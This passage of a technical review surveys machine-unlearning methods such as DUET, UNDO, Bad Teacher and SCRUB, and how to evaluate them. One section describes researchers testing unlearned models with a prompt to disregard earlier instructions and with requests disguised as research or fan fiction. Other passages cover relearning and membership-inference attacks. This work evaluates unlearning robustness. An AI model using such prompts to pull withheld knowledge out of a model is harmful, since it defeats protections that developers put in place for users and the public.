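Here $e_{x_t}$ is a vector with a 1 for token $x_t$ and zeros elsewhere. The student starts as a copy of the original model. Training minimises the cross-entropy between $p_t$ and the student's probabilities, summed over the passage, which is again equivalent to minimising the KL divergence.

Suppose the passage reads "The World Health Organization was founded in 1948", and the vocabulary has only four tokens:

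| Next token | Original score | Original probability | Target, $\gamma = 3$ | Target, $\gamma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 6 | 0.930 | 0.399 | 0.0006 |
| 1945 | 3 | 0.046 | 0.399 | 0.665 |
| 1950 | 2 | 0.017 | 0.147 | 0.245 |
| the | 1 | 0.006 | 0.054 | 0.090 |

The subtraction divides the odds of "1948" against any other token by $e^\gamma$, which is about 20 at $\gamma = 3$ and about 22,000 at $\gamma = 10$. At $\gamma = 3$, the correct year, "1948", ties with "1945" because its logit was originally 3 higher. The other tokens' probabilities keep the same ratios to one another, as they do in DELETE, and the two methods' targets converge as $\gamma$ grows.

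Like Bad Teacher's loss, UNDIAL's has a minimum that the student can reach. Dong and colleagues contrast this with gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), which push down the probability of the forgotten text with no set stopping point. When they trained a model to forget a set of BBC news articles, both of those methods eventually ruined it, while UNDIAL levelled off at every learning rate and strength they tried, without using any retain data. "Robust" in the paper's full title means that the training tolerates different settings, larger forget sets and repeated requests, not that the model resists attempts to recover the text.

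The other experiment used passages that GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, was known to have memorised. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version, a strength of 10 cut the overlap between the model's continuations and the real text from 0.344 to 0.070. But when the model received the correct preceding words, its top choice was still the memorised token 78% of the time, down from 95%. Many of those tokens are words that any model would predict, but the target lowers their scores by ten points too. Either the student stopped well short of its target, or the original model had scored the memorised token more than ten points above the next choice at most positions.

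Lowering the scores of function words such as "was" and "in" is wasteful and probably harmful. Dong and colleagues therefore tried a variant that trains only on nouns and names, which better preserved the quality of the model's writing for the same amount of forgetting. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) instead choose tokens by probability. In each forgotten passage, they lower the scores only at the half of the positions where the model was least sure of the next token, which tend to hold names, dates and technical terms. At the other positions, the target is the original model's unaltered prediction, so these positions serve as a retain set. Lowering scores at every position, which they describe as essentially UNDIAL, gave a worse trade-off on the TOFU questions about fictional authors than lowering them at 50% to 75% of positions.

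UNDIAL has had uneven results in later comparisons. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) found it the strongest existing method for making a 3-billion-parameter model forget 5% of the TOFU authors. When UNDIAL was used to remove 1% of the authors, the same model barely forgot anything.

### DUET: copying a prompted model

An instruction in the prompt can stop a language model from discussing Harry Potter. This takes one sentence and no training, but the next sentence in the prompt can undo it. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) trains a model to behave as though such an instruction were present. The teacher is the original model, with a sentence before each question telling it to answer as if it had never known the books. The student starts with the same weights but receives only the question, and training moves its scores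 towards the teacher's.

For a question $x$ and an instruction $c$, the loss is

$$L(x) = \sum_{i \in C_K} \ell\big(g^i_\theta(x),\ g^i_{\mathrm{ref}}(c \oplus x)\big)$$

where $g^i_\theta$ and $g^i_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the student's and the teacher's raw scores for token $i$, and $c \oplus x$ is the instruction followed by the question. $C_K$ is the set of $K$ tokens that the teacher scores highest, with $K = 1{,}000$ in the main experiments. The function $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which squares small differences but grows only in proportion to large ones, so a few outliers do not dominate.

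All these scores are for the first token of the answer. Zhong and colleagues argue that this token largely determines how the answer continues, since a reply that opens with "Unfortunately" is unlikely to go on to name Harry's owl. After training, the student's ten highest-scoring first tokens were all words like "Unfortunately", which had replaced the Harry Potter words.

The method needs little training data. For Harry Potter, a language model generated 100 factual questions from the books. The questions total 1,319 tokens, while the books contain roughly 1.44 million. Another 100 questions on unrelated subjects serve as the retain set. They use the same loss and the same instruction, which should not change the teacher's answers on other subjects. The method does not need answers to any of the questions, so users do not have to collect the material the model is supposed to forget.

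Zhong and colleagues say that DUET effectively removes undesirable knowledge while preserving general usefulness. They measured forgetting on 500 Harry Potter questions with ROUGE-L, which scores how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, fell from 39.99 to 5.98. Its score on questions it was meant to still answer fell from 84.29 to 78.33, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, stayed at 61%. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, a different model's accuracy in biology fell from 63.7% to 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

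UNDIAL appeared to do much worse on the same Harry Potter questions, scoring 29.09, but the comparison may involve a different method. Zhong and colleagues describe UNDIAL as shifting scores towards predefined refusal words, which is not the procedure that Dong and colleagues published.

The teacher in DUET retains everything it learned from the books and is only instructed to act as if it hadn't. A model that was never trained on them would behave differently. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the question is when a fictional author was born. The correct answer is 9 June 1951, but a model retrained without that author's data confidently answers 12 August 1971. A polite refusal is therefore the wrong target if the goal is deletion, though it could work if the goal is to remove an ability and nobody could get around the refusal.

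One of the paper's variations sets $K = 1$, so the loss adjusts the score of only one token, the one the teacher is most likely to begin with. The forgetting score was then 5.66, about as low as with a thousand tokens, although the model lost more of its ability on retained questions. Learning how to begin a refusal was apparently enough to produce nearly all the measured forgetting.

### Telling the model to ignore its instructions

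Zhong and colleagues then added a prompt telling the model to disregard earlier instructions and asked the 500 questions again. The prompted teacher's score rose from 4.52 to 37.62, almost back to the original model's level, while the student's rose only from 5.98 to 7.27. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that handle images and text. A prompted model recovered much of the private information it had been told to withhold, while a student distilled from such a model stayed almost unchanged.

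The test confirms that distillation moved the behaviour from the prompt into the weights. This is useful to a company that serves a model over the internet, because its users can write prompts but cannot access the weights. The test is weak evidence of forgetting, though, because it orders the student to ignore earlier instructions, and the student's prompt contains no instruction to forget.

Zhong and colleagues also disguised 100 questions as requests for academic research or fan fiction, asked each ten times, and had another language model judge whether the answers revealed the information. DUET's answers did so in 35.6% of cases, the lowest rate of the four methods tested. That is far more leakage than the ROUGE scores suggest, but the rate is hard to interpret because there is no figure for the original model, and gradient ascent, which scored zero on the ordinary Harry Potter questions,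 had a rate of 39.8%. The judge may have counted information that was already in the question as a leak, or this test may have used a gentler version of gradient ascent.

If a prompt recovers supposedly unlearned knowledge, that is strong evidence that the knowledge is still in the model, because prompting doesn't change the weights. The exceptions are when the prompt supplied the answer or the model guessed it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer prompts over further training, which produces a new model. Its attack, which emphasises key words in the question, recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as repeated random sampling did. A failed prompt is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because another wording might recover it.

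### Refusals that hide an intact answer

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) separates refusal from forgetting directly. The models it tested had learned the faces and biographies of invented people. Its method has one loss that copies refusals from a prompted version of the model, much as DUET does, and another that lowers the probability of the forgotten answer. Without the second loss, the refusals were nearly as good, scoring 4.10 from an automated judge instead of 4.42. But when the model had to choose among four options and could not refuse, it picked the right one 50% of the time, against 15.8% with both losses. A score below the 25% expected from guessing could itself give a clue to the answer, but the best simple rule for exploiting the model's ranking of the options was right only 30% of the time.

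A prompted teacher can also reveal the answer. Chen and colleagues block the forgotten words in their teacher's output because a teacher that sees part of the answer tends to complete it. In *LEAF-OPD*, Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this token by token. They took true answers from the original model and checked how much the instruction to refuse lowered the teacher's probability for each token. In one answer, which said that a fictional author was born in Kuwait City, the instruction had a strong effect on the first token, but the effect soon faded and was small by the name of the city.

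Their remedy is to train the teacher briefly to refuse more firmly, with as few as 20 examples about invented people, and then distil from it at every token of the answers the student writes. On TOFU, this cut the ROUGE-L overlap between a 7-billion-parameter model's answers and the true ones from 0.985 to 0.003 (here on a scale from 0 to 1). Training on the first token alone, with a teacher without the extra training, left the overlap at 0.45 or 0.92, depending on the direction of the KL divergence.

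This conflicts with the DUET results, where training on the first token was enough and extending the loss to whole answers mostly damaged general knowledge. The two experiments differ in model, loss and data, so they do not settle which approach is better. The results may differ because TOFU answers often begin by repeating the question, which makes the first token a poor guide to whether a fact will follow. DUET trains only on the first token, where the prompted teacher is most reliable, and a user who can write the first few words of the reply skips that position. In the closest test to this by Zhong and colleagues, the model had to continue passages about Harry Potter. Its score fell from 26.48 to 7.14, so the effect does extend beyond questions and answers.

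### What prompts leave untested

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that unlearned language models recover their lost knowledge surprisingly quickly this way. Zhong and colleagues report no relearning test of DUET, and Pang and colleagues report none of LEAF-OPD. In discussing future work, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether a model still holds the knowledge and merely refuses on the surface.

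Among the closely related methods of 2026, SHRED does have such a test, with a retrained model for comparison. Hu and colleagues made models forget 400 TOFU questions, then trained them for 200 steps on 40 of those questions. The average probability given to the true answers rose by 0.05 in the retrained model, by 0.15 in the SHRED model, by 0.47 after NPO, and by 0.67 after RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal signals on forgotten text. The answers were therefore easier to restore in the SHRED model than to teach to a model that had never learned them, but much harder to restore than after NPO or RMU.

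That result is not a substitute for testing DUET. SHRED lowers the scores of the forgotten names and dates wherever they occur in the passage, whereas DUET trains the student to begin its answer differently. A few examples of ordinary answers might be enough to reverse DUET's change.

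## Training a new or damaged student on an unlearned model's outputs

UNDIAL, DUET and SHRED start the student from the original model's weights, as Bad Teacher and SCRUB do. Lee and colleagues argue that these inherited weights are the problem and that no choice of target will fix it. They trained a copy of an original model until its outputs nearly matched a retrained model's, and the copy still relearned the lost ability much faster than the retrained model learned it. They therefore transfer the unlearned model's behaviour to a network with none of the old weights, or only part of them. Unlearn-and-Distill trains a new network. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs it, which takes less training.

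### Unlearn-and-Distill

Lee and colleagues developed the method on two small problems, using scaled-down versions of Google's open Gemma 2 language models. In the first, a 100-million-parameter model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean has to unlearn Korean. In the second, a 300-million-parameter model trained on English text and arithmetic has to unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

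The procedure is short:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, until it does badly on the forget set and still does well on the retain set. This is the unlearned teacher.
2. Create a student of the same design with random weights.
3. Run the pretraining text through both networks, and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position.

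For a passage $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the student's, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\ \|\ p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. Researchers call this order, with the teacher first, the forward KL divergence. It penalises the student most heavily for giving very little probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely. The temperature stays at 1.

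The student gets as many updates as the corresponding pretrained model did, because training has to rebuild everything the student is supposed to know. This takes far more compute than editing a model with a few hundred updates.

### Three ways to make the teacher

Lee and colleagues try three methods for the first step. GradDiff, or gradient difference, trains the model to predict retained text well and forgotten text badly:

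$$L = \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{retain}} - L_{\mathrm{forget}}$$

Both terms are ordinary next-token losses, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. As in SCRUB, the minus sign leaves the forget term without a minimum. At the highest learning rate tested, the loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 35.1. A model that gave the same probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5, so this teacher does much worse than guessing because it gives nearly all its probability to wrong tokens.

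MaxEnt, or maximum entropy, makes the model as uncertain as possible on the forget set. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, and it is highest when every token is equally likely. MaxEnt raised the Korean loss to 12.4, almost exactly the loss for a uniform guess, while the English loss barely moved, from 4.94 to 4.99. Bad Teacher also targets a uniform distribution, and maximising entropy amounts to minimising the KL divergence from that distribution with the two distributions in the opposite order. This target suits Korean because the model has to forget the whole language, but it would ruin a model that only had to forget one date.

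RMU trains selected layers so that text to be forgotten produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while retained text produces nearly the same activations as before. The later layers then have little useful information about the forgotten text, so the model predicts it poorly. RMU was the least successful of the three methods on the language problem. Even at the lowest learning rate, it raised the English loss to 5.46, and the Korean loss reached only 7.3.

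All three teachers may still hold a good deal of Korean in their weights. This doesn't affect a new student if its teacher's outputs contain no usable Korean, but the student will learn any that the first step leaves there. The quality of the first step therefore limits the result of the second, even though the second takes much more compute.

### What the student reads and what it copies

In the language and arithmetic experiments, the student trains on the same kind of data as the original model, including the forget domain. Half the text in the language experiment is Korean. No passage is labelled as one to keep or forget, and the loss is the same for all of them.

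The arithmetic data contains lines such as "36 / 9 = 4". In ordinary pretraining, the model learns to predict the "4" after the equals sign. In distillation, the target at that position is the teacher's prediction, which after MaxEnt is spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. The "4" in the text is never a target, although the student reads it as context for the next token. For "12 + 7 =", the teacher usually still favours "19", so the student learns to add.

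The student thus trains on a lot of Korean text and many division problems, but the loss rewards it only for matching the teacher's poor predictions on them. Leaving this text out would save computation but would require identifying it first.

Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a published model with two billion parameters, to remove the dangerous knowledge tested by WMDP. They did not have the model's pretraining data, so they substituted a mix of 35% educational web pages, 35% Wikipedia articles and 29% conversations written by language models, with a few questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia. Here they did not deliberately include text from the forget domain. The student trained on 300 million tokens, whereas Google had trained the original on two trillion.

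### UNDO

A new network has to relearn English as well as do without Korean, and UNDO saves some of that work by giving the student part of the unlearned model's weights. If $\theta_u$ stands for those weights, the student starts from

$$\theta_s = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N$$

The random values $N$ come from Xavier initialisation, a standard method for setting a new network's starting weights that chooses the spread of the values based on each layer's size. The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weight to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise that replaces it. Parameters that form a list instead of a table, such as biases, shrink but get no noise.

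Take a weight of 0.50, a random value of 0.20, and the settings $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which Lee and colleagues use when they compare UNDO with other methods. The new weight is

$$0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.200 + 0.012 = 0.212$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the student is identical to the unlearned model, so there is nothing to repair. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the student is a new network with none of the old weights, so UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

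Despite the word "noise" in the name, most of the damage at the usual settings comes from shrinking the weights. Only 0.012 of the 0.212 is random. If the trained weights are spread about as widely as those of a new network, the shrunken weights are typically almost seven times as large as the noise, and the pattern of large and small weights stays mostly intact. For Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero and $\alpha$ to 0.25, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and adds no noise. Shrinking can still do serious harm. A language model computes which earlier words matter at each position by multiplying two sets of weighted signals, so if both sets of weights shrink to 0.4 of their size, the product can fall to 0.16 of its size.

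The damage applies to every trainable weight, with no attempt to find the ones that store Korean. Distillation then restores the abilities that the undamaged teacher still displays. The student relearns English from the teacher's informative predictions for English text, but it can't rebuild Korean from the teacher's predictions for Korean text because they are uninformative.

This argument is weaker for UNDO than for a new network, because part of the old structure remains. Like the earlier losses, the distillation loss does not penalise Korean that stays hidden in the weights. Training that repairs the English may also repair parts of the network that both languages share. A higher $\alpha$ leaves less to revive but requires more training, and it slowed relearning in the experiments.

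*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal essay by the paper's first author, describes sufficient damage as apparently necessary for robust unlearning but not a guarantee of it. The amount needed probably depends on the model's size, how long it trained and which ability is being removed. A developer therefore cannot assume that a value of $\alpha$ from the paper will work, and still has to run relearning tests on the repaired model.

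### When to stop the repair

In the language and arithmetic experiments, UNDO's distillation stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or after one pass over the pretraining data, whichever comes first. The one-pass limit may end distillation before some students have recovered.

The stopping rule compares the student with the unlearned teacher, which may already be worse than the original model. In the arithmetic experiment, the original model solved 87.5% of the addition and subtraction problems and the MaxEnt teacher solved 79.5%. Training could therefore stop when the student reaches about 75.5%, 12 points below the original. The rule also doesn't measure performance on the forget set, so it can't detect whether the student regains the ability to multiply during the repair.

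Lee and colleagues expect the cost to be easier to justify for companies that already distil their large models into smaller ones, since they would only need to add an unlearning step first. This argument fits Unlearn-and-Distill better than UNDO, because a new student can in principle be any size, although the experiments used the same design for teacher and student. UNDO's student starts from the teacher's weights, so it must have the same size and design. A company could instead damage an existing smaller model, but that model might have its own knowledge of the forbidden subject.

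### How this differs from filtering the data

A developer could instead remove the Korean text from the pretraining data and train a new model on the rest. If the filter is perfect, this produces the retrained model that Lee and colleagues use as their reference. The developer could also distil the original model on the filtered text, which is similar to Unlearn-and-Distill but uses a teacher that hasn't undergone unlearning.

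| Procedure | What needs a label | What the new model reads | Its target at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then pretrain | Every passage in the pretraining data | Passages that pass the filter | The actual next token |
| Filter, then distil the original model | Every passage in the distillation data | Passages that pass the filter | The original model's probabilities |
| Unlearn, then distil | A small sample to forget and a small sample to retain | All the distillation text, unsorted | The unlearned model's probabilities |

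Filtering the text before distilling the original model is risky because the student can still learn the removed information from the teacher's predictions, as Hinton's student learned to recognise a 3 without having seen one. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities and wants a model to forget one of them. The filter removes every sentence about that city but keeps a harmless one that gives the location of the other data centre. When the original model predicts the city in that sentence, it may give both cities a high probability, and the student then learns the location the filter was meant to remove. Changing the teacher's predictions addresses this leak more directly than removing text, as long as the unlearning also works on sentences like that one.

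Filtering the data before ordinary pretraining involves no teacher that could leak the unwanted knowledge, but mistakes in the filter matter more because every Korean passage that gets through trains the model to predict Korean. In Unlearn-and-Distill, an unlabelled Korean passage doesn't train the student to predict Korean if the teacher has generalised from its labelled sample and predicts badly on all Korean.

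That sample can be small. Lee and colleagues put it at 0.01% of the pretraining data. In the language experiment, the MaxEnt stage ran for at most 100 updates with a batch size of four, or about 400 Korean passages if each batch is new. The developer also needs some labelled text to check the teacher and tell when the student has recovered, but this is also tiny compared with the pretraining data.

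The sample must isolate the ability, which is harder for dangerous biology than for Korean. Lee and colleagues had trouble with the texts that come with WMDP, probably because the passages to forget and those to retain differed in many irrelevant ways. A model can reach a low unlearning loss by responding to those differences and still answer the test questions. The researchers therefore used another language model to turn both kinds of text into questions and answers in the same format, which left subject matter as the main difference.

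Filtering a pretraining collection doesn't require people to read all of it, because a developer could train a classifier on this same sample of a few hundred passages and use it to sort the rest. The unlearned teacher may be doing much the same thing. If RMU makes the model produce noise on passages that look dangerous and leaves its other predictions alone, the unlearned teacher is in effect the original model with a classifier attached. Distilling it should then give about the same result as filtering the text with that classifier and distilling the original model. Whether this description is accurate depends on how much unlearning changes the model's predictions on harmless text. Small changes to those predictions could be what stops the data-centre leak, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

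Unlearning before distillation has a practical advantage over filtering the pretraining data, even if both sort text equally well. The developer can test the teacher and, if it retains too much, repeat the unlearning before starting distillation, which takes more compute. With filtering, the developer can see the effect on the model only after pretraining. This matters most when an ability comes from combining many passages that look harmless individually, because a classifier that judges each passage separately would not flag them. However, the test's reliability depends on its questions, and a teacher that refuses or fails on a test may still give informative predictions elsewhere in the pretraining text.

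### An ability or a set of records

The final abstract, for NeurIPS in late 2025, describes distillation as transferring behaviours while leaving "latent capabilities" behind. It rewords the June preprint but keeps its figures for labelling and compute, including the 60–80% of retraining compute that UNDO is claimed to need, at its strongest, to match the robustness of retraining. Lee and colleagues also list the same steps for both procedures in their November conference slides.

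The claim is about removing an ability, so a student passes if it relearns Korean no faster than the retrained model learns it. A capable model that passes might still infer a missing fact from the knowledge it retains.

Lee and colleagues do not claim to delete the influence of particular records, which is the goal of Bad Teacher and of SCRUB's privacy version. Their procedures would be poorly suited to that goal because the student processes text from the forget domain again during distillation. The teacher's predictions for English also come from a model that was trained on Korean, so any effect of the Korean data on those predictions can pass to the student.

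When a person asks a company to delete their messages, the request identifies the records, so the developer could at least leave them out of the distillation text. Their influence through the teacher would remain. The student may also behave differently from a retrained model on those messages, because MaxEnt trains it to guess evenly about them, whereas a model that had never seen them would still predict much of their ordinary wording.

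## Tests that look only at outputs

Chundawat and colleagues evaluated Bad Teacher, and Kurmanji and colleagues evaluated SCRUB, using only the models' outputs. The tests measured accuracy, output probabilities, and the success of attacks that use those probabilities. Such tests don't require access to a model's weights, but they are easy to misread because the best result often lies between the lowest and highest values.

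### Accuracy on the forgotten sub-classes

Chundawat and colleagues made two networks, ResNet18 and a vision transformer, forget one sub-class of CIFAR-100 at a time. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The table gives the percentage of pictures from the forgotten sub-class that each model put in the right superclass.

| Forgotten | ResNet18: original | ResNet18: retrained | ResNet18: Bad Teacher | Transformer: original | Transformer: retrained | Transformer: Bad Teacher |
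|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 82 | 3 | 2 | 98 | 9 | 17 |
| Mushrooms | 78 | 4 | 1 | 93 | 4 | 17 |
| Lamps | 77 | 14 | 5 | 94 | 13 | 21 |
| Babies | 93 | 82 | 77 | 96 | 92 | 77 |
| Sea | 97 | 83 | 84 | 96 | 85 | 79 |

On ResNet18, the student's accuracy differs from the retrained model's by an average of about 4 points. On the transformer, the average gap is 10 points. There, the student recognises more rockets, mushrooms and lamps than the retrained model does, but fewer babies and seascapes. More training would probably narrow the gap for rockets and widen it for babies. A developer could stop training at a different point for each unlearning request, but would need to know the retrained model's accuracy to choose that point.

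Accuracy depends only on the top label. Chundawat and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between the student's list of probabilities and the retrained model's, averaged over the forget set. The maximum distance is 1.41, which occurs when the two models are each certain of a different label. For rockets on ResNet18, Bad Teacher's distance was 0.67, although the accuracies differed by only one point. A student that spread its probability evenly over the 20 labels would be about that far from a retrained model that gave one label 70%. Amnesiac learning, an older method that trains on random labels, scored 0.70 for rockets, and both methods scored 0.65 for babies. Bad Teacher did clearly better on other kinds of data, such as one person's smartphone recordings, where its distance was 0.14 and amnesiac learning's was 0.52.

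The random target also affects the results when the student has to forget a whole class. A ten-class network retrained without the class never chose its label, but the student chose it for 4.2% of that class's pictures. Chundawat and colleagues attribute this to the untrained teacher, which gives every label a probability of about 10%, and count it as protection against exposure, though it is a small error relative to the retrained model.

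### The ZRF score

Chundawat and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no retrained model, called zero retrain forgetting, or ZRF:

$$\mathrm{ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{i=1}^{n_f}\mathrm{JS}\big(M(x_i),\,T_d(x_i)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model under test, $T_d$ is an untrained network and $n_f$ is the number of forgotten examples. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average $m$:

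$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

A score of 1 means that the model's outputs exactly match those of the untrained network. Bad Teacher uses that network as its incompetent teacher and trains the student to copy it. The score therefore measures nearly the same thing as the method's forget loss, and a good result mainly confirms that the training worked as intended.

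For rockets on ResNet18, the original model scored 0.87, the retrained model 0.93 and the student 0.99. Chundawat and colleagues read the rise from 0.87 to 0.99 as effective forgetting. Elsewhere they say that neither 0 nor 1 is desirable and that the ideal is the retrained model's score. By that standard, the student is as far above the target as the original model was below it. They report a divergence of 0.04 between the student and the retrained model for rockets, but the student's divergence from the untrained network was only 0.01. In all ten experiments in the table above, the student ended up closer to the untrained network than to the retrained model.

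"Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?" suggests that an owner with no retrained model use the ZRF score on a test set as the target. This is reasonable when the records to be forgotten are a random selection, but it works badly for a whole sub-class, such as rockets. The original model also recognises rockets in images it wasn't trained on, so its answers about them are a poor guide to how a model that has never seen a rocket would respond.

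The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A model that gave one of 20 labels a probability of 82% and split the rest evenly would score about 0.65 with natural logarithms, or 0.50 with the base-2 logarithms that a range from 0 to 1 implies. The original model was right about 82% of rockets, so if its confidence was similar to its accuracy, its published score of 0.87 is too high. The calculation may have included a further division, perhaps by the number of labels. That would not change the ranking of the models, but it would make the gaps between them look much smaller than they are.

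### SCRUB's three applications

Kurmanji and colleagues tested SCRUB on three uses of unlearning: removing biases, resolving confusion and protecting privacy. For removing biases, a higher error on the forgotten data is better. When they removed an entire CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet, SCRUB reached 100% error on that class and Bad Teacher reached 94.7%. SCRUB's error on the test set was 15.7%, close to the retrained model's 14.7%, while Bad Teacher's was 19.6%.

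The ranking is less clear when the forget set is only 100 pictures from a class. SCRUB got 70.3% of them wrong, Bad Teacher 34.7% and the retrained model 29.7%. SCRUB's higher error makes it the better method for removing a bias, but deletion requires an error close to the retrained model's, and Bad Teacher came much closer. On All-CNN, a simpler image network, SCRUB was closer, with an error of 29.3% against 25.7% for the retrained model and 1.7% for Bad Teacher.

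Kurmanji and colleagues tested the second use, resolving confusion, on a small five-class dataset with 100 training pictures per class. They labelled 50 pictures of class 0 as class 1 and 50 of class 1 as class 0, trained a model on the dataset, and then used each method to make the model forget the 100 mislabelled pictures. The table shows errors on 200 correctly labelled test pictures from the two classes. "Swaps" are pictures of one class that the model assigned to the other.

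| Model | ResNet: all errors | ResNet: swaps | All-CNN: all errors | All-CNN: swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.0% | 92.0 | 49.0% | 80.7 |
| Retrained | 24.0% | 18.3 | 19.0% | 11.3 |
| Further training on the retain set | 52.0% | 79.3 | 43.7% | 67.3 |
| Bad Teacher | 47.3% | 27.0 | 39.3% | 25.7 |
| SCRUB | 19.0% | 19.7 | 26.0% | 18.0 |

Bad Teacher removed most of the swaps but still made many other mistakes. On the ResNet it got about 95 of the 200 pictures wrong, and only 27 of those were swaps. It put the other 68 in one of the three remaining classes, compared with 20 for the original model and 30 for the retrained one. The method's target explains this well. The forget set consists of ordinary pictures with the wrong labels, and Bad Teacher trains the student to guess evenly about them, with only 50 correctly labelled pictures of each class to counteract this.

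SCRUB made fewer errors on the ResNet than the retrained model did. With three runs and a spread of 3.9 points, this could be chance, or SCRUB may have learned something from the forgotten pictures. Pushing a student away from "class 1" on a picture of class 0 gives it information about the right answer that the retrained model never gets. This would help somebody repairing a badly labelled dataset, but it would also mean that the pictures still influence the model.

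### Two verdicts on Bad Teacher

Chundawat and colleagues found that Bad Teacher came close to matching a retrained model and did little damage, but Kurmanji and colleagues concluded that it forgets poorly in every application and harms the model. Kurmanji and colleagues tuned their own version of Bad Teacher for the highest error on the forget set that did not harm performance on the retain set, while Chundawat and colleagues aimed for closeness to the retrained model. The starting models also differed. Kurmanji and colleagues trained without data augmentation, and their CIFAR-10 models fitted the training set perfectly. Chundawat and colleagues trained pretrained networks for only five more epochs.

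A third group, Shi, Liu and colleagues, has since tested both methods in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). They used each method to make a ResNet-18 forget a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. The retrained model misclassified 8.6% of those images, SCRUB 3.4% and Bad Teacher 0.8%. Neither method lowered test accuracy below the retrained model's. With a vision transformer and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bad Teacher misclassified 17.3% of the forget set, close to the retrained model's 14.7%, but its test accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 86.0% for the retrained model. SCRUB misclassified only 1.3% of the forget set and had a test accuracy of 86.3%.

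The damage that Kurmanji and colleagues observed also appeared on the transformer, so it was probably not just a flaw in their code. Their claim that SCRUB forgets better does not hold in general. On the evidence of these three papers, both methods need tuning for each network and forget set, and a comparison between them depends heavily on who tuned them and for what purpose.

### When an example is too well forgotten

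A common form of membership inference, which Shi and colleagues describe in detail, trains a small classifier to tell retained training pictures from test pictures using the model's confidence. The experimenter then applies the classifier to the forget set and reports the share it labels as training data.

Chundawat and colleagues report an attack probability, which they say should be lower after unlearning. For rockets on ResNet18, it fell from 0.982 to 0.002. The retrained model, which was never trained on rockets, scored 0.52. For babies, the retrained model scored 0.84. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Shi and colleagues, the attack classified 86.9% of the forget set as training data for a retrained model that had not been trained on any of it. If the attack on Bad Teacher worked in the same way, it mostly measured the model's confidence in its answer, which is often high even for pictures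 it was not trained on.

The fall to 0.002 therefore does not prove that privacy is better than with retraining. If a network is confident about most unfamiliar pictures but unsure about every rocket, an attacker can infer that somebody removed the rockets, just as they could from consistently wrong labels. The harm depends on what the owner deleted. An attacker who learns that rockets are missing has learned little, but if the forget set was one customer's photographs, unusually low confidence could reveal which customer asked for deletion.

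In the SCRUB paper's basic attack, Kurmanji and colleagues train a classifier on the unlearned model's losses to separate forgotten pictures from unseen test pictures of the same class, then test it on pictures held out from that training. If the losses on forgotten and unseen pictures are indistinguishable, the classifier is right 50% of the time. An unusually high loss can identify a forgotten picture as easily as a low one.

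For 100 forgotten pictures on the ResNet, the attack was right 65.3% of the time against the original model and 54.0% against the retrained one. Against SCRUB it was right 78.0% of the time, so unlearning had made those pictures easier to identify than before. Rewinding SCRUB to an earlier checkpoint lowered this to 58.67%, about the same as Bad Teacher's 59.67%.

On All-CNN, the attack succeeded 77.7% of the time against Bad Teacher, up from 71.4% against the original model, although Bad Teacher misclassified only 1.7% of the forgotten pictures. Bad Teacher's training may have lowered the model's confidence on the forgotten pictures without changing the top label, or it may have harmed predictions for unseen pictures more than for forgotten ones. Attack accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

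Longer training with Bad Teacher made the results worse. When Kurmanji and colleagues had a larger network forget ten CIFAR-100 pictures, attack accuracy rose from 62% after one epoch to 77% after ten. Error on those pictures rose from 66% to 96%, compared with 19% for the retrained model. Results from ten pictures are noisy, with spreads of 17 to 30 points between runs, but longer training also worsened the results with 20 pictures.

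### A separate attack for each example

The attacks so far use one rule for every picture. Some pictures are easy, and any competent model will be sure of them, while others are hard even for a model that trained on them. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, allows for this by working out what to expect for each picture individually. Kurmanji and colleagues adapted it to unlearning:

1. Train many "shadow" models on random halves of the data, so that the attacker knows which of them trained on a given picture.
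2. Apply the unlearning method under test to every shadow model, with many different forget sets.
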